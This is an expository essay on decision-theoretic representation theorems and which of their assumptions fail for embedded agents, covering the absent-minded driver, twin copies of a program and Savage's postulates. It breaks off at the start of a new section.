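# Representation theorems for embedded agents: which assumptions of Savage, von Neumann–Morgenstern and Jeffrey–Bolker fail

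## What the theorems are for, and what changes when the agent is part of the world

Decision theory explains and assesses choices in terms of the agent's beliefs and values. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A representation theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then there is a utility function, and in some theorems also a probability function, for which ranking the options by expected utility matches the agent's own ranking.

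John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one such theorem in 1944, and Leonard Savage published another in 1954. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a third in the 1960s, for a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had set out. Each rests on assumptions about how an agent relates to the world it acts in. Some of these assumptions become false or hard to interpret when the agent is a physical part of that world and other things in it can copy or predict the agent.

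### Preferences and what it means to represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of an agent choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. The agent's preference relation specifies, for each pair of cities, whether the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent between them. The preference relation is an ordering if it is complete and transitive. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if it ranks Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, it also ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.

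The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose the agent prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok, but Amsterdam to Cardiff. It starts with a ticket to Amsterdam, swaps it for one to Bangkok, swaps that for one to Cardiff, and pays a little to get the Amsterdam ticket back. It ends up with the ticket it began with and less money. The argument assumes that the agent will trade whenever it prefers what is on offer to what it has.

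Now suppose that the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. A utility function represents these preferences if it gives a higher number to whichever option the agent prefers, and equal numbers where the agent is indifferent. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 do this for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and so do 0, 1 and 100. For any finite set of options, a representing function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The function summarizes the ranking, and the mathematics does not require the numbers to be stored anywhere inside the agent.

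Utilities that record only the order of an agent's preferences can't be used to compare gambles. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of 0 and 5. But if only the order matters, the best outcome could just as well be labelled 10 instead of 5, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5. To measure the distances between options, the theorist has to ask about the agent's preferences over something richer than the options themselves, such as lotteries. If the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The theorist can choose the zero and the unit, as with temperature, but the agent's preferences fix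 the ratios between the gaps.

On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, preferences are choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On either view, the classic theorems take the agent's preferences as given. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which attributes goals and beliefs to systems based on their behaviour, does not assume that the theorist has direct access to those preferences. Someone observing a trained program usually lacks that access too, and has to infer the program's preferences before applying any of the theorems.

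### What the three theorems deliver

The theorems differ first of all in what the agent ranks.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with given probabilities. The theorem gives each outcome a utility, which is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that one number per outcome therefore encodes preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

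In Savage's theorem, the agent ranks acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state of the world. The theorem does not take probabilities as given. It derives from the ranking a utility function, again unique up to positive affine transformation, and a unique probability function over the states.

In the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem, the agent ranks propositions, including ones about its own acts ("I take the umbrella") as well as ones about the rest of the world ("it rains"). The theorem assigns each proposition a probability and a desirability, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* stresses that two probability functions can fit the same preferences and still disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

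### Two uses and an objection to both

One use of these theorems is to infer an agent's beliefs and values from its preferences. The theorist applies the theorem to those preferences and takes the resulting probabilities and utilities to be the agent's degrees of belief and strengths of desire. The other use is to argue that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, with degrees of belief that follow the laws of probability. The argument is that preferences ought to obey the axioms, and that an agent whose preferences obey them can be represented as an expected utility maximizer.

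Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can serve neither purpose, because being able to represent something in a certain way does not make it that way. A customer can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it remains a machine. In another example, Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain course of action would put her there, yet he prefers and takes the course that keeps her safe. Because preferences are the theorem's only input, it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow.

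Inferring beliefs from preferences therefore requires a further premise that connects the theorem's functions to the agent's actual state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma about that premise. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many of us will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2295 computer, and people reliably violate the axioms in psychology experiments. If the premise is a definition, so that "belief" means whatever the theorem assigns, then people who violate the axioms have no beliefs in that sense. Those who obey the axioms maximize expected utility by definition, so the advice to do so is empty.

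The argument about rationality has the same gap. Suppose Jones assigns the highest expected utility to drinking the old malt whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. He still satisfies the axioms as long as his preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximizer, such as one who disapproves of drinking. His preferences also do not force his degrees of belief to be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which turns 0.9 into 8, 0.5 into 0 and 0 into −1. These numbers break the laws of probability, but they keep propositions in the same order and yield the same preferences when combined with utilities by a suitably different rule. Meacham and Weisberg argue that degree of belief and utility are theoretical notions that need serious psychological research, and that norms of choice need to be defended case by case,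 as we defend norms in ethics.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses the construction by taking probability and utility as given and deriving from them which preferences an agent ought to have. He starts from a very restricted dominance principle, which requires an agent to prefer one act to another in a few cases, and then adds cases in which the agent must be indifferent. If an agent must prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, then it must prefer A to C. At each stage Easwaran checks that no new requirement reverses an old one, so he proves consistency, whereas the representation theorems assume it. With some natural assumptions, the resulting theory contains all the preferences of classical expected utility theory and some more, though it leaves certain pairs of acts unranked. He does not claim to have refuted the orthodox view, and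 his approach needs an independent source for the probabilities.

The psychological evidence does not carry over to artificial agents, since it concerns people, and an engineer can at least try to look for beliefs and goals inside a program. The logical gap remains, because a program whose choices fit the axioms might produce them by a process that contains nothing like a probability or a utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also appeals to causes when it addresses why we should expect agents to behave as if they maximized expected utility. Competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximizers, and reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an objective. Neither cause guarantees that the agent ends up with the utility function its designers had in mind.

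The theorems still have a more modest use, which is to show which patterns of preference can be described in terms of beliefs and values, and how much freedom remains in choosing the description. Meacham and Weisberg would reply that anyone content with "as if" claims could state the axioms and skip the theorem. That seems right for someone giving advice. But someone describing an agent needs the theorem, because only it settles whether two observers with the same data could attribute different beliefs to the agent. Starting from probabilities, as Easwaran does, does not avoid the issue either, because one still has to decide what the probabilities are about, and in particular whether the agent has any for its own acts. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, traces the difficulties that Savage-style theorems raise for both advice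 and description to this question about the agent's own acts.

### Agents inside the world they model

An embedded agent is physically part of the world it models, so its acts, beliefs and computations are facts in that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the idea with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He acts on it only through the controller and observes it only through the screen, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

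Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same material as the rest of it. She has no function to feed inputs into. Which act she takes is just another fact about the environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for her to choose a "better" act. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can also alter the parts she thinks with, for better or worse.

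Demski and Garrabrant argue that many current theories of rational agency put the agent in Alexei's situation. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment and picks the acts with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so no environment it considers could contain it.

A world larger than the agent may also contain copies of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one robot should act as though its decisions controlled both. Similar cases can arise in current AI development. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that several AI agents can be instances of one base model, and that agents solving similar tasks can independently arrive at similar strategies. In either case,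 one agent's actions are evidence about what the others will do. The embedded agents in their theory therefore predict their own actions along with everything else.

### Framework and decision rule

People can easily blame a theorem for bad advice that comes from somewhere else. A framework specifies what preferences rank and how to model beliefs and values, while a decision rule picks an act given those beliefs and values. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker as models of embedded agents, observes that people who speak of "Savage's decision theory" or "Jeffrey–Bolker" sometimes conflate the two.

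Jeffrey originally combined his framework with the evidential rule, which favours the act whose performance would be the best news. But the framework can also be combined with the causal rule, which rates acts by their expected effects. An objection to the evidential rule is therefore not by itself an objection to ranking propositions. The choice of rule still depends partly on the framework, because a rule can only use probabilities that the framework allows.

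The framework also determines what the agent's beliefs are about. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* starts from events that the agent can think about, treating tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks, and rejects the view that beliefs concern complete physical configurations of the universe. This is attractive for an agent in Emmy's position, who could never evaluate a whole universe. A critical review below the essay calls this a hint of a solution at best, because the essay does not specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns.

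### Two copies of one program

We compare the frameworks using one example. Two copies of the same trained program must each act "nice" or "nasty" without first seeing what the other does. The table gives the first copy's utilities, and the second copy's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Second copy nice | Second copy nasty |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy nice** | 5 | 0 |
| **First copy nasty** | 7 | 1 |

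Each copy assigns probability 0.9 to the other making the same choice it does, whether that choice is nice or nasty. The figure is below 1 because copies of a program can diverge, for instance if they receive different inputs or their outputs are partly random.

This is a version of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which Meulemans and colleagues use to contrast the evidential rule with the causal one. It also tests the frameworks themselves, before any decision rule is chosen. The 0.9 expresses the agent's belief about how the other copy's act correlates with its own, and a framework must be able to represent such a belief.

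### Three grades of failure

Hardly any theorem will fit an embedded agent perfectly, so it is more useful to ask which theorems still tell us something when their assumptions partly fail. The failures have three levels of severity, and the holiday example includes a simple case of each.

1. The theorem no longer applies. An agent that prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff has preferences that no utility function represents.
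2. The theorem applies only to an idealized agent or a smaller domain. An agent with no view on how Cardiff compares with the other two cities still has a representable preference between Amsterdam and Bangkok, and a theorist could also study an imaginary version of the agent with the gaps filled in.
3. The theorem applies but determines less about belief and value. If the agent ranks the three cities and no lotteries, its preferences fix the order of the utilities and nothing about the distances between them.

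The first grade is the worst, but how much the other two matter depends on what the description is for. Shrinking the domain matters little if the excluded options never come up, but a great deal if the excluded part is the agent's own act or the link between the two copies. Idealizing the agent invites an objection that Meacham and Weisberg make about people. We have no evidence about what goes on in the minds of beings whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, so we learn little about the agent we have from a claim about such beings. A failure of the third grade doesn't affect predictions of what the agent prefers, because every admissible pair of probability and utility functions yields the same ranking. But an auditor who wants to know what a program believes would get several incompatible answers and could not use the program's preferences to choose between them.

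## Ranking lotteries: von Neumann and Morgenstern

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to rank a large set of lotteries. The set must be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls closed under probability mixture. This means that for any two lotteries L and M in the set and any probability p, the set also contains the mixture pL + (1 − p)M, which yields L with probability p and M otherwise. The theorem also assumes that the agent treats a compound lottery, whose prizes are themselves lotteries, as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. This reduces to a 1/2 chance of Bangkok, 3/8 of Cardiff and 1/8 of Amsterdam, and the theorem assumes the agent doesn't care whether there were two draws or one.

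### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem has four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries instead of cities. The other two concern mixtures.

- Continuity: if the agent ranks M between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when it ranks pL + (1 − p)N at least as high as pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0.

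For a finite set of outcomes, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some function u assigns each outcome a number so that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where pₖ is the probability that L gives to the outcome oₖ. Any other function that does this has the form au + b, with a positive.

Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no odds of something better could make up for the risk of it. Many people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny risk of a fatal accident, even though they think they would never stake their lives for $10.

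Independence makes the value of a lottery linear in its probabilities, and it is the most disputed of the four axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against it in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L₁** | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| **L₂** | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
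| **L₃** | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| **L₄** | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ but L₃ to L₄. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so under independence it should not affect the preference. No utilities fit this pattern, because preferring L₂ to L₁ requires 0.34u($2400) to exceed 0.33u($2500) + 0.01u($0), and preferring L₃ to L₄ requires the reverse inequality. Gustafsson writes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the standard objection to independence as a requirement of rationality is that it conflicts with seemingly rational preferences like these.

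### Measuring a utility

The proof of the theorem measures utilities with matching lotteries, as in the Bangkok example. For the first of the two program copies, the best outcome is to be nasty while the other is nice (7), and the worst is to be nice while the other is nasty (0). Both being nice (5) matches a lottery with a 5/7 chance of the best outcome and a 2/7 chance of the worst, and both being nasty (1) matches one with a 1/7 chance of the best and a 6/7 chance of the worst.

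Independence then lets the theorist replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching mixture. Reducing the resulting compound lottery leaves only the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the best outcome the higher probability. A 0.9 chance of both being nice, with the worst outcome otherwise, becomes a 0.9 × 5/7 ≈ 0.64 chance of the best outcome. A 0.9 chance of both being nasty, with the best outcome otherwise, becomes a 0.9 × 1/7 + 0.1 ≈ 0.23 chance of the best outcome.

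These look like the lotteries that the acts "nice" and "nasty" offer, given the copy's belief that the other will probably do the same. But that belief doesn't come from the theorem, which covers options whose probabilities are already given. The encyclopedia contrasts such options with the position of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics but must still judge whether they apply to the day of the climb.

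For the copies, which act is better depends on the missing judgement. Someone who follows the causal rule assigns the same probability q to the other copy being nice, whichever act the first copy picks. "Nice" is then worth 5q and "nasty" is worth 7q + (1 − q) = 1 + 6q, which is always more. Either assignment of lotteries to acts is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that mixing has no side effects. In the mixture pL + (1 − p)M, each outcome's probability is p times its probability under L plus 1 − p times its probability under M. This assumption is harmless when a coin outside the agent's world does the mixing. But an embedded agent has to mix its acts by running a physical process, and other things in the world, including the agent's own later acts, may depend on that process.

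### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

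He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If his plan is to exit he gets 0, and if it is to continue he gets 1. Now let him continue with probability p at each exit, with a fresh random draw each time. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

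A fair coin gives 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3 and beats both plans that involve no chance.

This is consistent with independence, even though the axiom seems to require a mixture of continuing and exiting to fall between the two, and this one is better than either. Piccione and Rubinstein build the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms into their model as conditions on preferences over lotteries of final outcomes. When p = 2/3, the driver faces a lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/3, 4 with probability 2/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. Its expected utility is 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3, as the theorem requires.

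The driver's problem violates the assumption that mixing two policies mixes their lotteries. Always exiting gives 0 for certain and always continuing gives 1, so a mixture of those lotteries in proportions 1/3 and 2/3 is worth 2/3 and offers no chance of getting home. The driver would face that mixture if he tossed a weighted coin once, in the bar, and followed the result at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing once at the outset never beats the best deterministic plan. Randomizing afresh at each decision can beat it only if the agent may pass through two situations in one journey that it cannot tell apart.

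The theorem therefore still applies, but only to preferences over lotteries on where the driver ends up. It does not justify treating "continue with probability 2/3" as a mixture of "continue" and "exit".

An embedded agent can easily be in the driver's position. The wiki entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the two decisions are correlated only because the agent's memory is limited, with no outside predictor involved. A program that keeps no record between calls and receives the same input twice has the same limitation. If its output is a fixed function of its input, it can't use the best policy, which is randomized, and can get a payoff of at most 1. In their reply to commentators, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) also insist that we can't assume a randomizing device is available.

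Two exact copies of a program give a milder example. Suppose both are nice with the same probability p and make independent draws. Each copy's expected payoff is then 5p² + 7p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 5p − p². At p = 1/2 this is 3.25, whereas it would be 3 if both copies followed a single coin toss. The difference does not change which policy is best, since the expected payoff is still highest at p = 1.

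### What the driver thinks at an exit

Most of the debate about the driver concerns what happens once he is on the road. Suppose he has planned to continue and now reaches an exit. He gives probability 1/2 to this being the first exit, so leaving appears to be worth 2, while his plan is worth 1. He has learned nothing he did not expect and his goals are the same as before, yet he wants to change his plan.

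Randomizing does not remove the problem. Under the best policy he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so it is natural for him to give the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he can now reset p for this exit and any later one, he expects

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which peaks at p = 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only policy he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that policy is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

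Aumann, Hart and Perry deny in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he leaves with probability 1/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

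Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking why the driver should think that changing his mind at this exit is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. The question is a good one for a program, because editing the code changes what it does on both occasions. But the dispute is about what the driver should believe and what he controls at an exit, not about how to rank outcome lotteries. Both sides agree that the best policy, judged from the bar, is to continue with probability 2/3.

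### A predictor that penalizes randomizing

Mixing two policies can also be worse than following either one. Suppose a program must press one of two buttons, worth 3 and 2. A predictor has read the program's code and pays nothing if the program will choose at random. If mixing the policies mixed their lotteries, a fair coin toss between the buttons would be worth 2.5. Instead, the toss and every other mixture are worth 0.

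This case also violates continuity if we apply that axiom to policies. A prize worth 2.5 lies between the two buttons in value, but no way of randomizing between them is as good as that prize. The driver's payoff, by contrast, changes smoothly with p.

The reply is the same as before. The policy "toss a coin" leads to 0 for certain, and the agent ranks that lottery correctly. It can also rank an even chance of 3 and 2, which it might receive from someone whose coin the predictor ignores. But the theorist must first work out how the world responds to each policy, and the theorem doesn't show how to do this. The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the policy in training. The practical lesson for measuring a program's utilities with lotteries is to randomize outside the program and describe each lottery by what finally happens.

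### Writing the manner of choosing into the outcome

In the last two cases the agent cares only about its payoff, and randomizing matters because of its effects. Some agents care about the randomizing itself. A parent with one car to give may be indifferent between giving it to the son and to the daughter, but prefer tossing a coin to either, because a toss is fair. Independence implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving the car to either child.

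*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for dropping the axiom, reports Benja Fallenstein's defence of it against this example. If the parent cares how the choice was made, the description of the outcome should include that. "The son gets the car after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the son gets the car because I said so", and it can have a higher utility. Redescribing the outcomes in this way also makes the choices in Allais's example consistent with the axiom, if what people dread is the disappointment of getting nothing after passing up a sure $2400.

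The essay objects that this makes the axiom impossible to violate, since we can explain away any pattern of choices by adding detail to the outcomes. An axiom that fits all behaviour can't show that anyone is choosing badly. How much the axiom still rules out depends on how much detail we add. If outcomes record only that a toss took place, independence still has consequences. A parent who is indifferent about which child gets the car by a toss must also be indifferent between a 90:10 toss and a 50:50 one. If the parent cares about the odds, we have to include them in the outcomes too. Tosses with different odds then have no outcomes in common, so independence no longer links the parent's attitude to one toss with their attitude to another.

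The repair also adds impossible lotteries to the agent's domain. The theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over outcomes, including the one that yields "the son gets the car after a fair toss" with certainty. If the toss was fair, the son was not certain to get the car, so the lottery contradicts the description of its own prize, and an embedded agent could never be offered it. The driver and predictor cases don't need this repair, because computing the right lottery over payoffs is enough.

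### Should an agent that chooses policies give up independence?

Some writers conclude that embedded agents should abandon the Independence axiom altogether. Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, argues that it makes sense only when probabilities concern which possible world is actual. Events in a world that is not actual can't affect events in the actual one. But an agent may also be unsure where it is within a world, and events at two places in the same world can affect each other.

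His example is an agent who goes to sleep and wakes as two people, an original and a clone, in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Exactly one vaccine works, each is equally likely to be the one, and the goal is for at least one of the two people to receive it. They succeed with probability 1/2 if both press A or both press B, and with certainty if both press C. Yet to someone who does not know which person they are, C looks like an even mixture of A and B.

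Wei Dai considers two ways of describing the consequences. If they are local, such as "I receive vaccine A", they have no utility of their own, because their value depends on what the other person gets. If they cover both people, a choice has the same consequences in either room, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the choice. He suggests this means expected utility theory may not apply. It seems more accurate to say that the global description keeps the axioms but gives up the probability of being in one place or another. Vladimir Nesov's reply to the post supports this reading, since he proposes choosing a whole strategy at once, which must prescribe the same act in situations the agent can't tell apart.

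Nesov thinks the problem extends to ordinary uncertainty, and cites counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The expected value of a policy of paying is 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and that of refusing is $0. Once the coin has landed tails, refusing saves $100. The agent can pay without violating independence, even though it appears to rank paying and refusing one way on their own and the other way when each is mixed with the heads branch. The axiom applies only when both mixtures share the same third lottery, and here the heads branch pays $10,000 under one policy and nothing under the other.

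A different challenge targets the main argument for obeying the axioms. As Schwarz sets it out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, an agent that violates the axioms is disposed to make sequences of choices that are sure to leave it worse off than it could have been. *On The Independence Axiom* traces the best version of this argument to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, which derives independence from two conditions. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to carry out the plans it makes. "Consequentialism", in Hammond's sense, requires each choice to depend only on what is still possible when the agent makes it. An agent can keep dynamic consistency and drop consequentialism, as Edward McClennen recommended in 1990 under the name "resolute choice". Such an agent evaluates all its plans at the start, picks the best and sticks to it, so nobody can extract money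 by tempting it to switch halfway.

In a comment that the essay quotes, Scott Garrabrant gives a reason for dropping the second condition. Every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about the possible worlds their observations rule out, but an "updateless" agent still cares about those worlds when it chooses a policy. For agents that contain several sets of values, he also proposes an alternative he calls geometric rationality. It computes a lottery's expected utility separately for each set of values and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the results.

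His example is a couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will move there. With two people of equal weight, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so the product gives the same ranking. Suppose California is worth 10 to Bob and 4 to Alice, and the other utilities are as follows.

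| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlanta** | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| **Boston** | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| **California if possible, otherwise Atlanta** | 8.4 | 5 | 42 |
| **California if possible, otherwise Boston** | 9.2 | 4 | 36.8 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but prefers Atlanta as the fallback if Bob doesn't get the job, because he already does so well in the worlds where he gets it. If the job falls through, a trader can't charge the couple a penny to switch to Boston, because they still want to follow their policy of choosing Atlanta.

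Unlike the driver, the couple really do violate independence. The California branch is identical in both policies and the lotteries are correct, yet the ranking still reverses. Distinguishing "Atlanta" from "Atlanta after losing the chance of California" would not be enough to restore the axiom, because with only a 1% chance of the job the same rule makes Boston the better fallback. The outcome would have to record the odds, and the axiom would then lose its content, as it did for the parent. The example assumes that Bob cannot efficiently compensate Alice for moving to Boston. If he could, both might do better with a side payment.

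Elliott Thornley, commenting on the essay, raises a dilemma for resolute choice, taken from Gustafsson's work. When it is time to carry out the plan, the agent either acts against its current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them to suit the plan, which does nothing to defend the original ones. The essay's author replies that the agent's preferences were about the whole course of events from the start and never changed. Alice and Bob can give the same answer, but it commits them to caring about prospects they have already lost. Garrabrant thinks a rational agent may do so, and neither Hammond's result nor the threat of exploitation proves him wrong.

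The essay's own example, an agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth, is less convincing. When gains and losses multiply its wealth, the agent acts as if utility were the logarithm of wealth, and when they add to it, as if utility were wealth itself. The author infers that the agent's ranking of two gambles can depend on a third. A commenter objects that an agent with one fixed objective will act differently in different processes without changing how it ranks final outcomes. The author replies that this agent ranks final wealth together with the process that produced it, so the dispute is again about what counts as an outcome.

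*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggests, crediting Garrabrant, that an economy might violate independence and still last. People who care about some event spend money preparing for it, and so have less influence if it does not happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes the economy's preferences in the worlds without it. Economies nevertheless become more powerful over time. The post calls this only a "maybe-example", because its author knows of no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself against thieves and invaders. It adds that we also lack such an account for an expected utility maximizer whose parts could acquire goals of their own.

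## Separating acts from states: Savage

Savage's theorem is meant to recover both what an agent values and what it believes from its preferences alone. To do this, Savage separates what the agent does from everything it is uncertain about. That separation is hard to keep when the agent is also uncertain about itself.

### Acts, states and outcomes

In Savage's omelet example, as Gaifman and Liu retell it in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and John must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

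| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| **Break it into a saucer first** | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| **Throw it away** | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act, each cell is an outcome, and each column is a state, which John does not control. An event is a set of states.

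The theorem needs many more acts than these three. The agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, a requirement the philosopher John Broome named the rectangular field assumption. These functions include the constant acts, such as one that produces a six-egg omelet whether or not the egg is rotten. Savage uses constant acts to define preferences between outcomes. The agent prefers outcome x to outcome y if it prefers getting x in every state to getting y in every state.

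### The six postulates

The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as" and ≻ means "better than". I write (x on E, else f) for the act that gives x in event E and the same outcomes as f in all other states. An event is null if the agent does not care what its acts yield there. Savage takes this to mean that the agent is certain the event won't happen. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) lists the following postulates, which I restate in this notation.

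- P1 (ordering): for all acts, f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h then f ≽ h. Without this there is no ranking to represent.
- P2 (the sure-thing principle): (x on E, else f) ≽ (x on E, else g) exactly when (y on E, else f) ≽ (y on E, else g). If two acts have the same outcome in E, changing that shared outcome does not change their order. This lets the theorist ignore the states where two acts agree, and so talk about preferences "given" an event.
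- P3 (state neutrality): if E is not null, x ≽ y exactly when (x on E, else f) ≽ (y on E, else f). A better outcome is better wherever it occurs. This carries the ranking of constant acts over to each part of the table.
- P4 (independence of beliefs from tastes): if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then (x on E, else y) ≽ (x on F, else y) exactly when (x′ on E, else y′) ≽ (x′ on F, else y′). An agent that would rather stake a car on rain than on snow would also rather stake a cup of coffee on rain. Its choice of bet therefore shows which event it considers more likely, whatever the prize.
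- P5 (nontriviality): x ≻ y for some outcomes x and y. If the agent were indifferent to everything, its bets would reveal nothing.
- P6 (event continuity): if f ≻ g, then for any outcomes x and y we can divide the states into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that (x on Eₖ, else f) ≻ g and f ≻ (y on Eₖ, else g) for every k. However terrible x is, some events are so unlikely that getting x there would not spoil the better act. This makes it possible to turn "more likely than" into numbers.

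Savage's theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy these postulates, there is exactly one probability function P over events, and a utility function u that is unique except for its zero and unit, such that the agent ranks acts by

U(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ),

where f gives the outcome xₖ in event Eₖ. A seventh postulate extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

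The proof first ranks events by likelihood. P4 makes this ranking independent of the prize, and P2 ensures that adding the same separate event to both sides of a comparison leaves it unchanged. These properties do not guarantee that a probability function fits the ranking, and Gaifman and Liu cite a 1959 counterexample with five states. P6 provides that guarantee by supplying events small enough to measure the others against. Ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the agent considers rain more likely than 307 of them together but less likely than 308, its probability for rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008, and more tosses narrow the range further. Once every event has a probability, each act corresponds to a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities.

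P6 requires infinitely many states, which seems demanding for an agent smaller than its world, but this requirement is not essential to Savage's result. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove a more general theorem, without going through lotteries, that allows some finite cases, such as a finite number of equally likely states. The difficulties below arise even with only two states.

### States that already contain the act

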